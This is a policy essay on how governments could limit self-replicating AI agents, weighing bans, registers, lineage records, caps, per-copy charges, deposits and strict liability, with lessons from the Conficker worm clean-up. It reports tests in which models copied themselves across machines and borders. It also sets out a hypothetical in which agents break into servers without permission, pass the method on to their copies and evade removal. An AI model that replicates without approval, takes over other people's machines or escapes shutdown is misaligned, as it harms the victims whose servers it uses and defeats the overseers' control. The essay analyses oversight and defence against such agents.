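The EU's rules on systemic risk apply to whoever provides the model, not to a firm that builds a product with it. If training the model took more than 10^25 operations, its provider has to consider how other people's software might affect the risks, including the risk of self-replication. If the firm uses a smaller model, probably nobody has that duty.

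The start-up does have some duties under the AI Act. If the agent talks to people in the EU, it must tell them they are dealing with a machine. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* shows that the EU has postponed its stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027. Bookkeeping isn't normally one of those uses. If the start-up moved into recruitment, it would have to arrange human oversight of the agents, which might be difficult with thousands of copies that nobody had approved.

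The start-up can lawfully let its population of agents double every month. It never signed the White House accord, so the accord doesn't bind it. A hosting company could forbid self-replicating programs in its contract, but the agents could rent from a competitor. Scotts, by contrast, needed permission from the US Department of Agriculture before planting its engineered grass outdoors.

Suppose one agent finds a poorly secured server, runs a copy there without paying, and writes down how it did so. Later copies inherit the note and break into more servers. Because they pay no rent, they can afford to make more copies than agents that pay for their servers. The break-ins are unauthorised access, but the founders neither ordered them nor knew about them, so prosecutors might struggle to convict anyone. The founders' legal position would be much worse if they kept collecting fees after a victim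 complained.

The victims could sue the start-up for negligence, arguing that a careful firm would have monitored its agents or required approval for each copy. They would first have to trace the intruder to the start-up, which has no legal duty to keep a record of its agents' copies. Even if they won, a firm with 12 employees might not have enough money to pay thousands of victims. A judge could also order the founders to shut the agents down, but they might not be able to if they kept no master key.

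## What could a government do to limit replication?

The bookkeeping start-up can let its agents double every month because no law requires anyone to approve, record, limit or pay for each copy. A government could require any of these, and could also make the owner pay for any harm the copies do. The options differ in how much a regulator has to know, and each one fails against some kind of replicator.

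### Prohibition and prior authorisation

In March 2024, leading scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere agreed on a list of prohibitions at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) prohibits AI systems that can replicate or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The prohibition covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so a firm couldn't avoid it by having its agent build a slightly different successor.

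The IDAIS wording forbids the ability to replicate, not just the act. It requires human assistance as well as approval, so an agent that had permission but did all the work itself would violate it. Some of the models in the Fudan tests probably violate it already, since they needed only an instruction and a login. Banning the ability gives the earliest warning, because a regulator can test a model before anyone releases it. IDAIS would make developers prove that their systems stay within the limits, and would have governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds. But an agent copies itself using the ordinary skills of a system administrator, so a ban on those skills would cover many useful models, including some that anyone can already download.

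The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society run it, and more than 300 prominent people have signed. It gives self-replication without human authorisation as one example of what governments might prohibit, but it endorses no particular prohibition and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats, which makes it easier to sign. One signatory is Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 model spread to all eight machines in most of Anthropic's trials. The signatures therefore show wide support for having some limits, but are much weaker evidence of support for limiting self-replication. The organisers expect a treaty to set the rules, national regulators to license advanced systems, and an international body like the nuclear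 inspectorate to check compliance.

A government could require prior authorisation, which forbids replication unless a named authority or person has approved it first. A firm could still own a model capable of copying itself, as long as the model doesn't do so without permission. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry likewise propose to "gate replication", and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that the control should be centralised. A central authority could see the whole population and refuse to let a dangerous variant spread, which no single customer can do. Boudry, their main critic, agrees in Quillette that the danger depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

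Approving copies one at a time soon becomes impractical. The start-up's population would grow from 2,048 to 4,096 in its twelfth month. If a person spent ten minutes on each new copy (an invented figure), the month's approvals would take about 341 hours, or full-time work for two people. The next month's would take four people. Approving only the first copy would amount to approving all its descendants. A workable permit would have to state how many copies the owner may make, over how many generations, on whose machines and until what date. To set these limits, the authority would need to know what the system does, how well the owner contains it and what R might be if it escaped, and it could be wrong about any of these. Permits also wouldn't control people who release worms, since they don't apply for them.

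In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need the government's permission before developing or distributing certain advanced models, and that a new department could order a dangerous system off the internet. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that a company that broke the rules could be forced to dissolve. The bill is aimed at systems that match or exceed human abilities, or that have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, so it might not cover a small model that spreads across televisions.

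Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. A ban on self-improvement alone could miss an agent that makes exact copies of itself, because exact copying isn't improvement. The Beijing wording covers both copying and self-improvement.

### Registering each copy

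A firm could also write the limits in advance and let software apply them. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a register that links every AI agent to a person or company that answers for it. They reason that agents replicate too fast for anyone to decide each case at the time. Under their scheme, copying would work like this:

1. The responsible person sets the agent's limits, including how many copies it may make, how many generations may follow, where they may run and how much they may spend. A law would set the minimum requirements.
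2. When the agent tries to copy itself, a separate program checks the request against those limits and refuses it if it exceeds them.
3. If the program allows the copy, the register creates an entry for it beneath its parent's. The copy receives a digital credential that gives it no more authority than its parent had.
4. Banks, airlines and other businesses check the credential before they deal with the copy.
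5. If the responsible person revokes the parent's credential, all its descendants lose theirs.

A limit on copies per agent can be much looser than it sounds. If each agent may make b copies and the limit is d generations, the number of descendants can reach

b + b² + … + b^d

If each agent can make three copies and copying stops after five generations, one agent can have 363 descendants. With ten copies each, it can have 111,110. The scheme therefore also sets ceilings for the whole group. One ceiling limits how often the copies may ask a person for a decision, because a growing population could otherwise send more requests than anyone can answer. If the copies exceed it, the software can suspend further copying until the person catches up. An agent can't approve a request from a copy it made.

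A government or an accredited organisation could own the register, but Blycha and colleagues want it to be independent of every firm whose agents it lists. Its public part wouldn't name the agents' owners. The EU will also require a register of some high-risk AI systems, but its register will record each system and its provider without tracking individual copies.

Registration works best against agents that need to do business. An unregistered Automaton agent would struggle to rent a server or sell a service if most firms refused to deal with it. Registration does little to stop an agent that steals what it needs. Blycha and colleagues concede that their scheme can't stop someone from copying an open-weight model onto hardware outside it, or stop a replicating agent from breaking into a device. They suggest building the credential into a special chip in robots and vehicles, so that revoking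 it could stop the machine. An intruder could still use the machine's processor to run a model, and existing devices don't have the chip.

Blycha and colleagues also claim that the register would reduce harm in proportion to the share of agents on it. This seems too optimistic, because careful firms would register first, and most of the harm might come from the few owners who never did. The share of businesses that refuse unregistered agents probably matters more, because it determines how much such an agent can obtain. The size of the benefit is still unknown, and Blycha and colleagues plan to measure it with simulations. A government that adopted the scheme could replace the register's software, but it would depend on Nooriam, the company that developed the scheme's protocols, to specify and certify them.

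The case for registering agents early is stronger. An agent that joins the register late has no record of who authorised its previous actions, and nobody may be able to trace the copies it has already made. If the start-up's agents had to register only after a year, the register would begin with 4,096 entries and no record of which agents were copied from which.

### Lineage records and revocable variants

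A regulator can't tell how a copy differs from its parent just by knowing who owns it. Rana and Singh want developers of "high-impact" agents to keep lineage records showing which copy came from which and what changed. The records would cover prompts, memories, tools, reward models, settings and any changes to the model itself. This would put into practice Müller and colleagues' proposal to treat model variants as genetic material.

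Such records would be useful in a recall. Suppose the start-up has eight agents after 90 days, and one of them writes the note about how to break into servers. By day 360 there are 4,096 agents, and 512 of them descend from the one that wrote the note. With a complete record, the firm can stop those 512 without interrupting the other customers' bookkeeping, instead of having to search or stop all 4,096. But a record of parentage is enough only if notes pass from parent to offspring. The agents in the Hugging Face incident shared methods on a message board, so a useful record would also have to show what each agent copied from others.

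Rana and Singh would also assess whether a system could start to evolve, which they put as the question "Can this system become a lineage?" An assessor would look for five things:

- whether the system can create copies or new instances by itself;
- whether changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist;
- what produces those changes, such as rewriting or further training;
- what makes some versions spread more than others;
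- what the system can reach, such as web browsers, rented computers or robots.

This would catch dangers that a test of the model alone would miss. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Such an agent could be rather different a few days after the developer tested the model.

Permission to release the agent would then depend on several conditions. The agent couldn't obtain cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. It would have to run in a sealed environment, with independent logs of its riskier actions, and pass shutdown tests agreed in advance. Each variant would carry a digital signature, a code calculated from its file with a secret key, which the developer could revoke. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches, and a host that checks it can refuse to run the altered version.

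The signature shows only that the developer approved this version, which may still be unsafe, and it protects only machines that check for it. The agent's memory is a particular problem because it changes constantly. If the signature covers memory, the developer has to sign a new version after every task. If the signature leaves memory out, the note about breaking into servers can spread under a valid signature.

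Rana and Singh call these conditions thresholds and say they should be measurable, but their short letter gives no numbers and doesn't define "high-impact", so a regulator would have to decide how much lasting change to allow. But the ban on obtaining cloud computers needs no number, and it would forbid the start-up's product because its agents rent their own servers.

### Caps, and customer checks by computing providers

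A cap limits how many copies may run at once. A government could give each firm its own cap, or set one total and let firms buy and sell permits within it. Separate caps are easier to check but don't limit the total, because new firms can enter and existing ones can split into several companies. Under a shared total, the firms that earn the most from each copy will tend to buy the permits, though a rich firm might also buy them to keep rivals out.

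To choose a good cap on the number of copies, the regulator needs to know what the copies earn and what harm they do. It also needs a current count. A population that doubles every three days can grow about a thousandfold between monthly counts. The owner would therefore need a permit before starting each copy, and in practice the regulator would need to keep a register of copies.

Firms that rent out computers could supply much of the information. A government could require them to identify their customers, as banks must. They would find out who pays for each machine, ask whether an agent controls the account, and report any account that keeps opening others. Under Blycha and colleagues' rule for businesses, they would go further and refuse any agent without a valid registration. That refusal would deny a replicator that covers its own expenses part of what Zuse called the frame.

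A single hosting provider can't enforce a cap on the total number of copies an owner runs. If the cap is 600 and an owner rents 100 machines from each of ten hosts, each host sees only 100 copies while the owner runs 1,000. The hosts would have to report to the same register. Even then, they couldn't count copies on foreign servers, home computers or hijacked devices. A cap also doesn't make the permitted copies safer, and it has no direct effect on copies that have escaped.

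### Charges and deposits

A government could charge the owner for each copy and let the owner decide how many to run. In the earlier example of external costs, a charge of $40 a copy would make the firm stop at 600, as would a $40 insurance premium. The regulator needs to estimate the expected harm but doesn't need to know the firm's earnings. The charge should fall if containment improves, so a firm that cuts its copies' chance of escape by 90% would pay $4 a copy. A flat charge would give the firm a reason to run fewer copies but not to make them safer.

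Agents that pay for their own offspring respond differently to a charge. In the market described earlier, each of N such agents earned about 100 − N/20 dollars, and the population grew until none of them earned anything, at about 2,000. A $40 charge would stop growth at 1,200, twice the best number for a single firm. Stopping it at 600 would require a $70 charge, because each agent ignores the $30 of income it takes from the others. If customers gain that income through lower prices, the right charge is closer to $40. A regulator that knew the harm exactly could still set the wrong charge if it didn't know who decides to make the copies.

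An owner can avoid a charge on copies by not declaring them. A deposit partly corrects this. The owner pays when it makes a copy and gets the money back when it proves that the copy has stopped running, as with a returnable bottle. Suppose the deposit is $500 and a firm loses track of 1 per cent of its copies. Lost deposits cost it an average of $5 for each copy it makes. If better records cost $3 a copy and cut losses to 0.2 per cent, the firm saves $4 a copy in lost deposits, so it will buy them.

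A deposit would also slow agents that save up for their own offspring. The start-up's agents save $2 a day and need $60 to start a copy. A $60 deposit would double the wait from 30 days to 60, and after 360 days there would be 64 agents instead of 4,096. But a one-off payment wouldn't change the point at which growth stops, because an agent that earns more than it spends can still save for offspring. To lower that point, the government would have to keep charging for as long as the copy runs.

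A deposit refunded on deletion has a weakness, because deletion is hard to prove. Unlike someone returning an empty bottle, an owner can delete one copy of a program in front of an inspector and keep another. A host can confirm that it has wiped a rented machine, but this shows only that the copy on that machine is gone. The owner also still has a reason to hide copies from the start.

Deposits are too expensive a way to cover rare disasters. In the earlier example, each copy had a 0.001 chance of doing $40,000 of damage. A deposit covering that damage would tie up $40,000 per copy, or $40 million for 1,000 copies. At 5 per cent interest, this would cost the firm $2,000 a year per copy, to cover an expected harm of $40. A surety bond, in which another company promises to pay up to a fixed amount, is cheaper because nobody has to set aside the full sum for each copy. According to Blycha and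 colleagues, the legal scholar Kevin Werbach would make such a bond part of the highest of three levels of registration for AI agents.

### Strict liability and firms too small to pay

A regulator has to estimate harm in advance to set a charge. Under strict liability, courts can wait until harm occurs and make the owner pay for it, even if the owner was not careless. This leaves the task of predicting harm to the owner, which usually knows the product best.

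Strict liability also means that victims don't have to prove what a careful firm would have done. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. A court may have to decide which safeguards were adequate for a technology that changes every few months, whereas under strict liability it would only have to decide whether OpenAI's agents caused the damage.

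A liability rule based on control can even reward neglect. Blycha and colleagues cite the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who notes that under agency law, a person's liability for an agent depends partly on how much control that person has. The operator of an AI agent might therefore reduce its liability by controlling the agent less. A founder could do this by giving each agent its own wallet and keeping no master key. Strict liability removes this advantage if it applies to whoever launched the agents.

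However, a firm can't pay more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion of harm (these numbers are invented too). The expected harm is $50 million. But the firm would lose at most $1 billion, so it expects to pay only

0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million

Suppose that a safety measure costs $10 million and halves the chance of the disaster. It prevents $25 million of expected harm but saves the firm only $500,000, so the firm won't buy it. A firm worth $1 million with the same product expects to pay $1,000 and has almost no financial reason to be careful. A large company could put itself in the same position by moving its riskiest replicators into a small subsidiary, unless the law made the parent company liable as well.

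Compulsory insurance is meant to close this gap. If the law requires cover for the full $50 billion, an insurer that charges the expected loss will set the premium at $50 million, or $25 million if the firm takes the safety measure. After paying for the measure, the firm is $15 million better off. Partial cover may not be enough. If the insurance and the firm's own money total $10 billion, the measure saves the firm only $5 million, so it still won't pay for it. In this example, the total has to exceed $20 billion before the measure is worth buying.

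An insurer might be unable to pay $50 billion either, and might refuse to cover a product with no record of losses. The insurance requirement would then effectively ban that product, which could be right if nobody can afford the damage, but bad if insurers are just unfamiliar with the risk. A government could cover losses above some amount and charge the firm for it, but it would again have to estimate the risk. The premium also has to depend on how careful the firm is. If the insurer can't judge that, insurance compensates the victims but doesn't make the disaster less likely.

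Blycha and colleagues worry that strict liability would discourage firms from using agents at all if it arrived before there was a practical way to manage or insure the risk. They prefer businesses to divide liability among themselves by contract, because insurers can price an agreed division in advance. This is useful for a supplier and its customer, but the owner of a hijacked television has signed no such contract, and Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out how their records would affect liability to such people. A rule about external costs is needed mainly for these strangers. To use it, they would still have to show whose agent did the damage, which is difficult without a lineage record.

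### When a cap is safer than a charge

A regulator that knew everything could reach the same number of copies with either a cap or a charge per copy. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman showed how the two differ when the regulator doesn't know the firm's costs or earnings. A charge fixes what the firm pays for each copy but leaves the number of copies uncertain, while a cap limits the number however much the firm would pay to exceed it.

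Adding some uncertainty to the earlier example shows why this matters. The nth copy now earns the firm either 80 − n/10 or 120 − n/10 dollars. The firm knows which, but the regulator thinks both equally likely. In the first case, every copy does $40 of harm. Under a $40 charge, the firm makes 400 copies if earnings are low and 800 if they are high, which is the right number each time. The best single cap, 600, allows 200 copies too many if earnings are low and 200 too few if they are high.

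Now suppose that each copy after the 500th does $200 of harm. The $40 charge works badly if earnings are high, because the firm still makes 800 copies. Raising the charge to $70 would hold the firm to 500, but if earnings turned out to be low, the firm would make only 100. A cap of 500 avoids both mistakes. The table gives the firm's earnings minus the harm to outsiders. It leaves out the charge because the government receives what the firm pays.

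| Harm from each copy | Rule | Low earnings | High earnings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | Charge of $40 | $8,000 | $32,000 | $20,000 |
| $40 | Cap of 600 | $6,000 | $30,000 | $18,000 |
| $40, then $200 after the 500th | Charge of $40 | $8,000 | −$16,000 | −$4,000 |
| $40, then $200 after the 500th | Charge of $70 | $3,500 | $27,500 | $15,500 |
| $40, then $200 after the 500th | Cap of 500 | $7,500 | $27,500 | $17,500 |
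| $40, then $200 after the 500th | Charge of $40 and cap of 500 | $8,000 | $27,500 | $17,750 |

Weitzman's formula gives the average advantage of a charge over a cap. Applied to this example, it is

σ² × (b − h) / (2b²)

where b is how much less each further copy earns than the one before, h is how much more harm it does than the one before, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about earnings. In the first case, b is 0.1, h is zero and σ² is 400, so the charge is better by $2,000, as in the table. If h is larger than b, the result is negative and the cap is better. (A sudden jump in harm isn't a steady slope, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to the second case, but the reasoning is the same.) Uncertainty about the harm itself doesn't favour either tool unless it is connected with uncertainty about earnings.

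A cap is safer than a charge where harm rises steeply past some number of copies, as it does in attacks that depend on numbers. Mirai's network of hijacked devices, for example, could take large websites offline, which ten hijacked cameras couldn't have done. Adding a charge below the cap works slightly better than the cap alone, because the firm then makes fewer copies when they are worth less to it.

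The first copy to escape may found a population that does all the damage, in which case each further copy adds less expected harm than the one before. Weitzman's comparison then favours a charge, but the more important decision is whether to allow the product at all, since the best number of copies can be zero, as it was in the earlier case of a $400,000 loss.

### What a count of copies misses

Caps and charges both depend on a count, and it isn't obvious what to count. Fifteen television boxes that jointly run one model could count as one copy or fifteen. Blycha and colleagues' register would include every helper an agent creates, even one with a different job, so a single task might add dozens of entries that last a few seconds.

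Copies also differ in what they can do. The 133,000 copies that might fit on a network of hijacked televisions would together have about as much computing power as 40 high-end data-centre chips. A cap of 1,000 copies would forbid that population but allow a firm to run 1,000 copies, each on its own chip of that kind, with about 25 times the output. A firm that reached its cap could give each copy a faster chip. A limit on total computing power would prevent this, but it would not stop a small worm, which needs hardly any. Access matters too, since a thousand agents that can only read invoices are probably less dangerous than one with the passwords to a hospital.

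The number of copies made matters more for evolution than the number running at once. Suppose a firm keeps 500 copies running and replaces each one every day with its offspring. It makes 182,500 copies a year. If one new copy in 100,000 can evade removal, as in the earlier example, the firm should expect nearly two evaders a year. A second firm that makes 10,000 copies, each of which runs for a year, should expect only 0.1 evaders. A cap of 1,000 copies running at once would restrict only the second firm, even though it should expect fewer evaders.

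In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze argues that the ability to evolve is relevant to regulation because mutation makes the consequences of replication much harder to foresee. In his experiments, populations that switched off mutation stopped evolving, however many copies they made. A regulator worried about evolution should therefore ask how many *changed* copies a firm makes and whether the changes persist, which is close to what Rana and Singh propose to assess. A regulator worried about escape needs an estimate of R outside the owner's premises, since 400 copies with an R of 1.5 there are more dangerous than 5,000 that can't reproduce.

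### Comparing and combining the tools

| Tool | What it regulates | Who acts | Information needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition or prior authorisation | The ability to replicate, or the act | A public authority, or a person it names | The system's abilities and containment | Some people never apply, and one approval can lead to many copies |
| Registration | Each copy's link to a responsible person | The owner, an independent register and other businesses | Parentage, limits and identity | It misses copies that steal what they need |
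| Lineage records and signatures | Changes between copies | The developer, with auditors and hosts | Every lasting change and its source | Memory changes too often, and a signed copy can be unsafe |
| Cap | The number of copies running | A regulator | Earnings, harm and a current count | The count may not reflect the danger |
| Customer checks | Access to rented computers | Computing providers | Who pays and who controls the account | Owners use several hosts, or hijacked devices |
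| Charge | The cost of each copy | A regulator or tax office | Expected harm for each copy | Owners hide copies, or the rate is wrong |
| Deposit | The retirement of copies | The owner and whoever holds the money | Proof that a copy has stopped | The owner may keep another copy |
| Strict liability with insurance | Harm after it happens | Courts and insurers | Who caused the harm, and how careful the firm is | The loss exceeds the cover, or nobody can trace it |

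Prior authorisation and registration work well together, because the permit sets limits and registration allows them to be checked at every copy. Customer checks make it harder for an unregistered agent to rent a machine. Strict liability needs a lineage record so that victims can trace the damage, and insurance so that someone can pay for it. A government could require proof of insurance before it issues a permit, so that an insurer with its own money at risk would also examine the product.

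None of these combinations deals well with an open-weight model that spreads through hijacked devices. Such a model has no permit to revoke and doesn't rent computers, and it may have no owner whom anyone can find. A rule that applied before a developer published the weights could still prevent this, but only for models that aren't already public. After publication, people would have to rely mainly on securing the devices.

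The start-up would be easier to regulate. Suppose it had a one-year permit for 500 agents, a bond to cover damage, and hosts that refused unregistered copies. It could not register a 501st copy. If one agent wrote a note about breaking into servers, the firm could look up which others had received it and revoke them, and the bond would pay at least some of the victims. But a copy already running on a stolen server could run without registration or a host's permission until somebody found it.

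## Could limits on replication be enforced?

To enforce a limit, somebody has to find a copy, which may be on a stolen server, trace the copy's owner, stop the copy and remove whatever has spread from it. These tasks are easiest with a hosted model, because one company runs the copies and keeps the records. The best-documented attempt with software that nobody hosted is the campaign against Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008.

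### Seeing a copy

A company that hosts a model receives every request its agents make, so it can track the growth of their population if someone reads the records. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't receive these requests when others run it. A firm that rents out the computer an agent runs on can see processor use and network traffic, but the owner of a hijacked television probably sees nothing. Engineered plants usually look like any others, so someone has to suspect a field and test it.

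Conficker infections were unusually easy to detect because of the way the worm was controlled. Every day, each infected computer checked a list of internet addresses for new instructions. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, registered the addresses first and pointed them at their own servers, known as sinkholes, which logged every machine that connected. Some internet providers used these logs to identify infected customers, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009). An AI agent that chose its own next steps wouldn't need to fetch instructions, so defenders might have no such list to work from.

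Even with the logs, counting infected computers was hard. The sinkholes recorded 223 million IP addresses in 2009, although the worm had probably infected fewer than 15 million computers. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, explain that a German internet customer typically got a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer might keep one for months. They used hourly averages to compare countries, which was accurate enough to show a trend but would not be accurate enough to enforce a cap of 600 copies.

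### Tracing the owner

Investigators can trace a hosted agent to a customer through its account and means of payment. They can trace a modified gene to the firm that made it, as happened with Bayer's LL601 rice, even if nobody can prove how it escaped. Open weights are less helpful. They identify only the model's developer, who may have had nothing to do with the copy, since anyone could have downloaded the same file.

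The first version of Conficker checked for a Ukrainian keyboard, so some analysts suspected that its author lived in Ukraine and wanted to avoid breaking local law. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to an arrest. But nobody had publicly identified the author when the defenders reviewed their work in 2010, and iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* lists this among the main failures.

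The police had more success when they traced payments. In April 2009 some infected machines installed a fake anti-virus program, which almost a million people bought for $50 to $100. Two years later the FBI and foreign police forces arrested several people connected with that business. A replicator that earns money for someone leaves similar payment records, but one that somebody releases out of malice or curiosity may not.

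### Stopping Conficker

The host of a model can refuse requests from agents that run on it, and a firm that rents out servers can end a lease. Nobody could switch off the millions of privately owned computers that the Conficker worm had infected, so its opponents tried to cut off its author's access to them. A similar attempt had failed in 2008, when the security firm FireEye registered the addresses used by a spam network called Srizbi. FireEye stopped after about two weeks because of the cost, and the criminals regained control.

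This time many organisations shared the work. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, lists Microsoft, anti-virus firms, university researchers and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks malicious software. The companies that ran .com, .org and several other address endings also took part, and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, waived its fees. The worm tried 250 addresses a day, and its author needed only one of them. By 12 February 2009 the group had registered every address the worm would try over the next ten days.

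The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day under more than 100 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The defenders had less than three weeks to organise registries around the world. Most registries cooperated, although a few said their laws wouldn't allow it. China agreed quickly, though the defenders had worried about its response. In March the defenders accidentally left two addresses unregistered, and nearly a million computers received the new version in all.

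The longer list was less useful to the author than it looks, because each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses. An address that the defenders missed would reach about 1 per cent of the machines that day, compared with all of them under the old system. A bigger problem for the defenders was that machines with the new version could pass updates directly to one another, which no registry could prevent.

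Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought the effort against the Conficker worm had kept its author from using the network of infected computers. They were judging their own work, but nobody did use Conficker for the large attack that experts had feared. The publicity may also have scared the author off, or the author may never have planned such an attack.

### Removing what had spread

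The group considered its inability to remove the worm from infected computers its biggest failure. A year after the worm appeared, between 5 million and 13 million computers still had its two older versions. Microsoft had published a patch before the worm's release, but about 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009. Nearly a million machines were still infected about six years after the outbreak, according to Asghari and colleagues.

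After infections peaked, typically around the end of 2010, the number of infected machines fell by 37 per cent a year in the median country, halving about every 18 months. At that rate, a million infected machines would take almost 30 years to fall to one.

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers and clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found no sign that those with centres removed Conficker faster. Few countries had one, so the comparison could have missed a small benefit. Some internet providers may have ignored Conficker because its author had lost control of it. That would have been short-sighted, since about 15 per cent of the addresses infected with a newer threat, GameoverZeus, also appeared in Conficker's logs.

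Software updates seem to have made more difference. Countries with high rates of unlicensed software had infection peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with low rates, after allowing for general technological development. People who run unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off updates for fear that one will disable their copy. Two North American internet providers said that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm. Most owners of infected systems didn't know about the infection, according to DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record*.

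### When partial cleaning is enough

A clean-up can end an outbreak without reaching every machine. For a worm,

R = b × T

where b is the number of machines that each infected machine infects per day, and T is the average number of days before somebody cleans it. Suppose an invented worm starts on 1,000 machines, and each infected machine infects another every 20 days on average. The table assumes that there are plenty of vulnerable machines left.

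| Average time before cleaning | R | Infected machines after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.5 | 20,086 |
| 24 days | 1.2 | 4,482 |
| 18 days | 0.9 | 368 |
| 10 days | 0.5 | 0 |

Cutting the average time a machine stays infected from 30 days to 24 slows the outbreak, and cutting it to 18 ends it. The faster clean-up has to continue, though. If a government cleaned 90 per cent of the infected machines in one day and then went back to the old 30-day average, R would still be 1.5, and the worm would regain its previous numbers in about 138 days.

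Patching has a more lasting effect because a patched machine can't catch the worm again through the same weakness. If owners patched a third of the vulnerable machines, a third of the worm's attempts would fail and R would fall from 1.5 to 1. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, made a "vaccination" tool for Conficker after organisations reported that cleaned computers had been reinfected.

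Conficker's numbers were steady for months at about 6 million, by Dark Reading's *Conficker Showdown*, so R must have been close to 1. Later the population shrank by about 0.9 per cent a week. If T is measured in weeks, that implies

R = 1 − 0.009 × T

If the average machine stayed infected for ten weeks, R was 0.91. New infections were replacing most of those that people removed, so more patching would help most. If the average machine stayed infected for two years, R was only about 0.06, and the worm lasted because hardly anyone was removing it, so faster cleaning would help most. The logs don't show which duration is closer to the truth.

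The same arithmetic applies to living products, and probably explains why StarLink maize disappeared and Scotts's bentgrass didn't. If the copies can evolve, R may also rise during the clean-up.

### After the weights are public

A rule on developers can stop a dangerous open-weight model only before its release. Edwards and Emberson, of the research organisation Epoch AI, reported that open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January (*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, May 2026). A regulator that first saw a worrying ability in a closed model might therefore have about four months before an open one could match it. The estimate comes from a general index of ability, so the gap for replication could be different. *How far behind are open models* argues that the real lag is almost twice what public tests show, which would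 make it close to eight months.

Either gap is long enough to test models and warn people, but leaves little time to pass a law. An American law also wouldn't bind a Chinese developer that published its model in China, and several of the models that replicated in tests are Chinese.

After a company releases a self-replicating system, control passes to other people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, explains that one organisation can govern all the agents it runs itself, and several organisations can agree on shared rules. The open internet has no central authority, and a firm operating there depends on infrastructure that it doesn't control.

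Computing hosts have the most direct control over the replication of large AI models, which need expensive chips that relatively few firms rent out. They have much less control over small models that could run on household devices.

Payment services can cut off agents that rent the machines they run on. Cryptocurrency makes this harder, but police can sometimes seize it. In 2024 they seized €69 million in cryptocurrency from one suspect during an international action against several criminal networks, according to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2025). Cutting off payments won't stop a copy that steals its computing power.

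Device makers can act against that kind of copy, mainly before it arrives, by closing security holes and installing updates automatically. These measures often come too late for devices already in use. Trend Micro's *VPNFilter Two Years Later* reports that VPNFilter, a type of router malware, had infected more than 14,000 networks when Shadowserver began counting and was still on 5,447 over two years later. Infections fell by roughly 38 per cent a year, about the same rate as Conficker's. Trend Micro expects some of them to last until people replace the routers. A maker of $55 television boxes has little reason to keep writing updates after the sale unless a law requires it.

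### Moving abroad, and companies without people

A firm could register in a country with no limits, rent servers in another and sell to customers in a third. Its agents could also move between countries. In Palisade's test, copies crossed three borders in under three hours.

A government can regulate what firms sell in its market, wherever they are based. The EU does this with its AI Act, which covers foreign providers that put their models on the European market. A firm that wants European customers then has a reason to comply. This doesn't work on a firm that sells nothing in Europe but whose stray agents break into European servers.

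An owner could also hide behind a subsidiary with almost no assets, and some legal scholars think an owner could even leave a company without any people in it. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described the method in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). A founder forms a limited liability company and signs an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a particular program's output. The founder then transfers the necessary property to the company and resigns as its only member. If the company survives the resignation, the program can in effect own money and sign contracts through it.

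Many American states dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule. Matthew Scherer disputed his reading of the law in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019), and courts haven't settled the question. Lynn LoPucki took the possibility seriously in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He expected memberless companies to do best in crime, and doubted that any one government could stop them, because companies can easily move to another jurisdiction and governments compete to register them.

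LoPucki may be too pessimistic about a company that does lawful business. Such a company still needs banks, hosts and customers, and a government could forbid them to deal with a company that can't name a living person responsible for it. A founder could also remain strictly liable after resigning. Neither rule would do much about a founder whom nobody can identify, and a program that steals its computing power doesn't need a company.

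### What governments have agreed

No treaty limits AI replication, but police cooperate against malicious software. The Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its members to outlaw hacking and help with one another's investigations, though neither China nor Russia has joined. On 12 November 2026, police from several countries announced that they had seized 235 servers and 257 internet domains used by three criminal services, according to Shadowserver's *News & Insights*. These services depended on servers that police could locate, but a worm that passed from one television to another might not depend on such servers.

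The United States and China have made less progress. American officials went to talks in Switzerland in 2024 hoping to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated the danger as theoretical and raised American export controls instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

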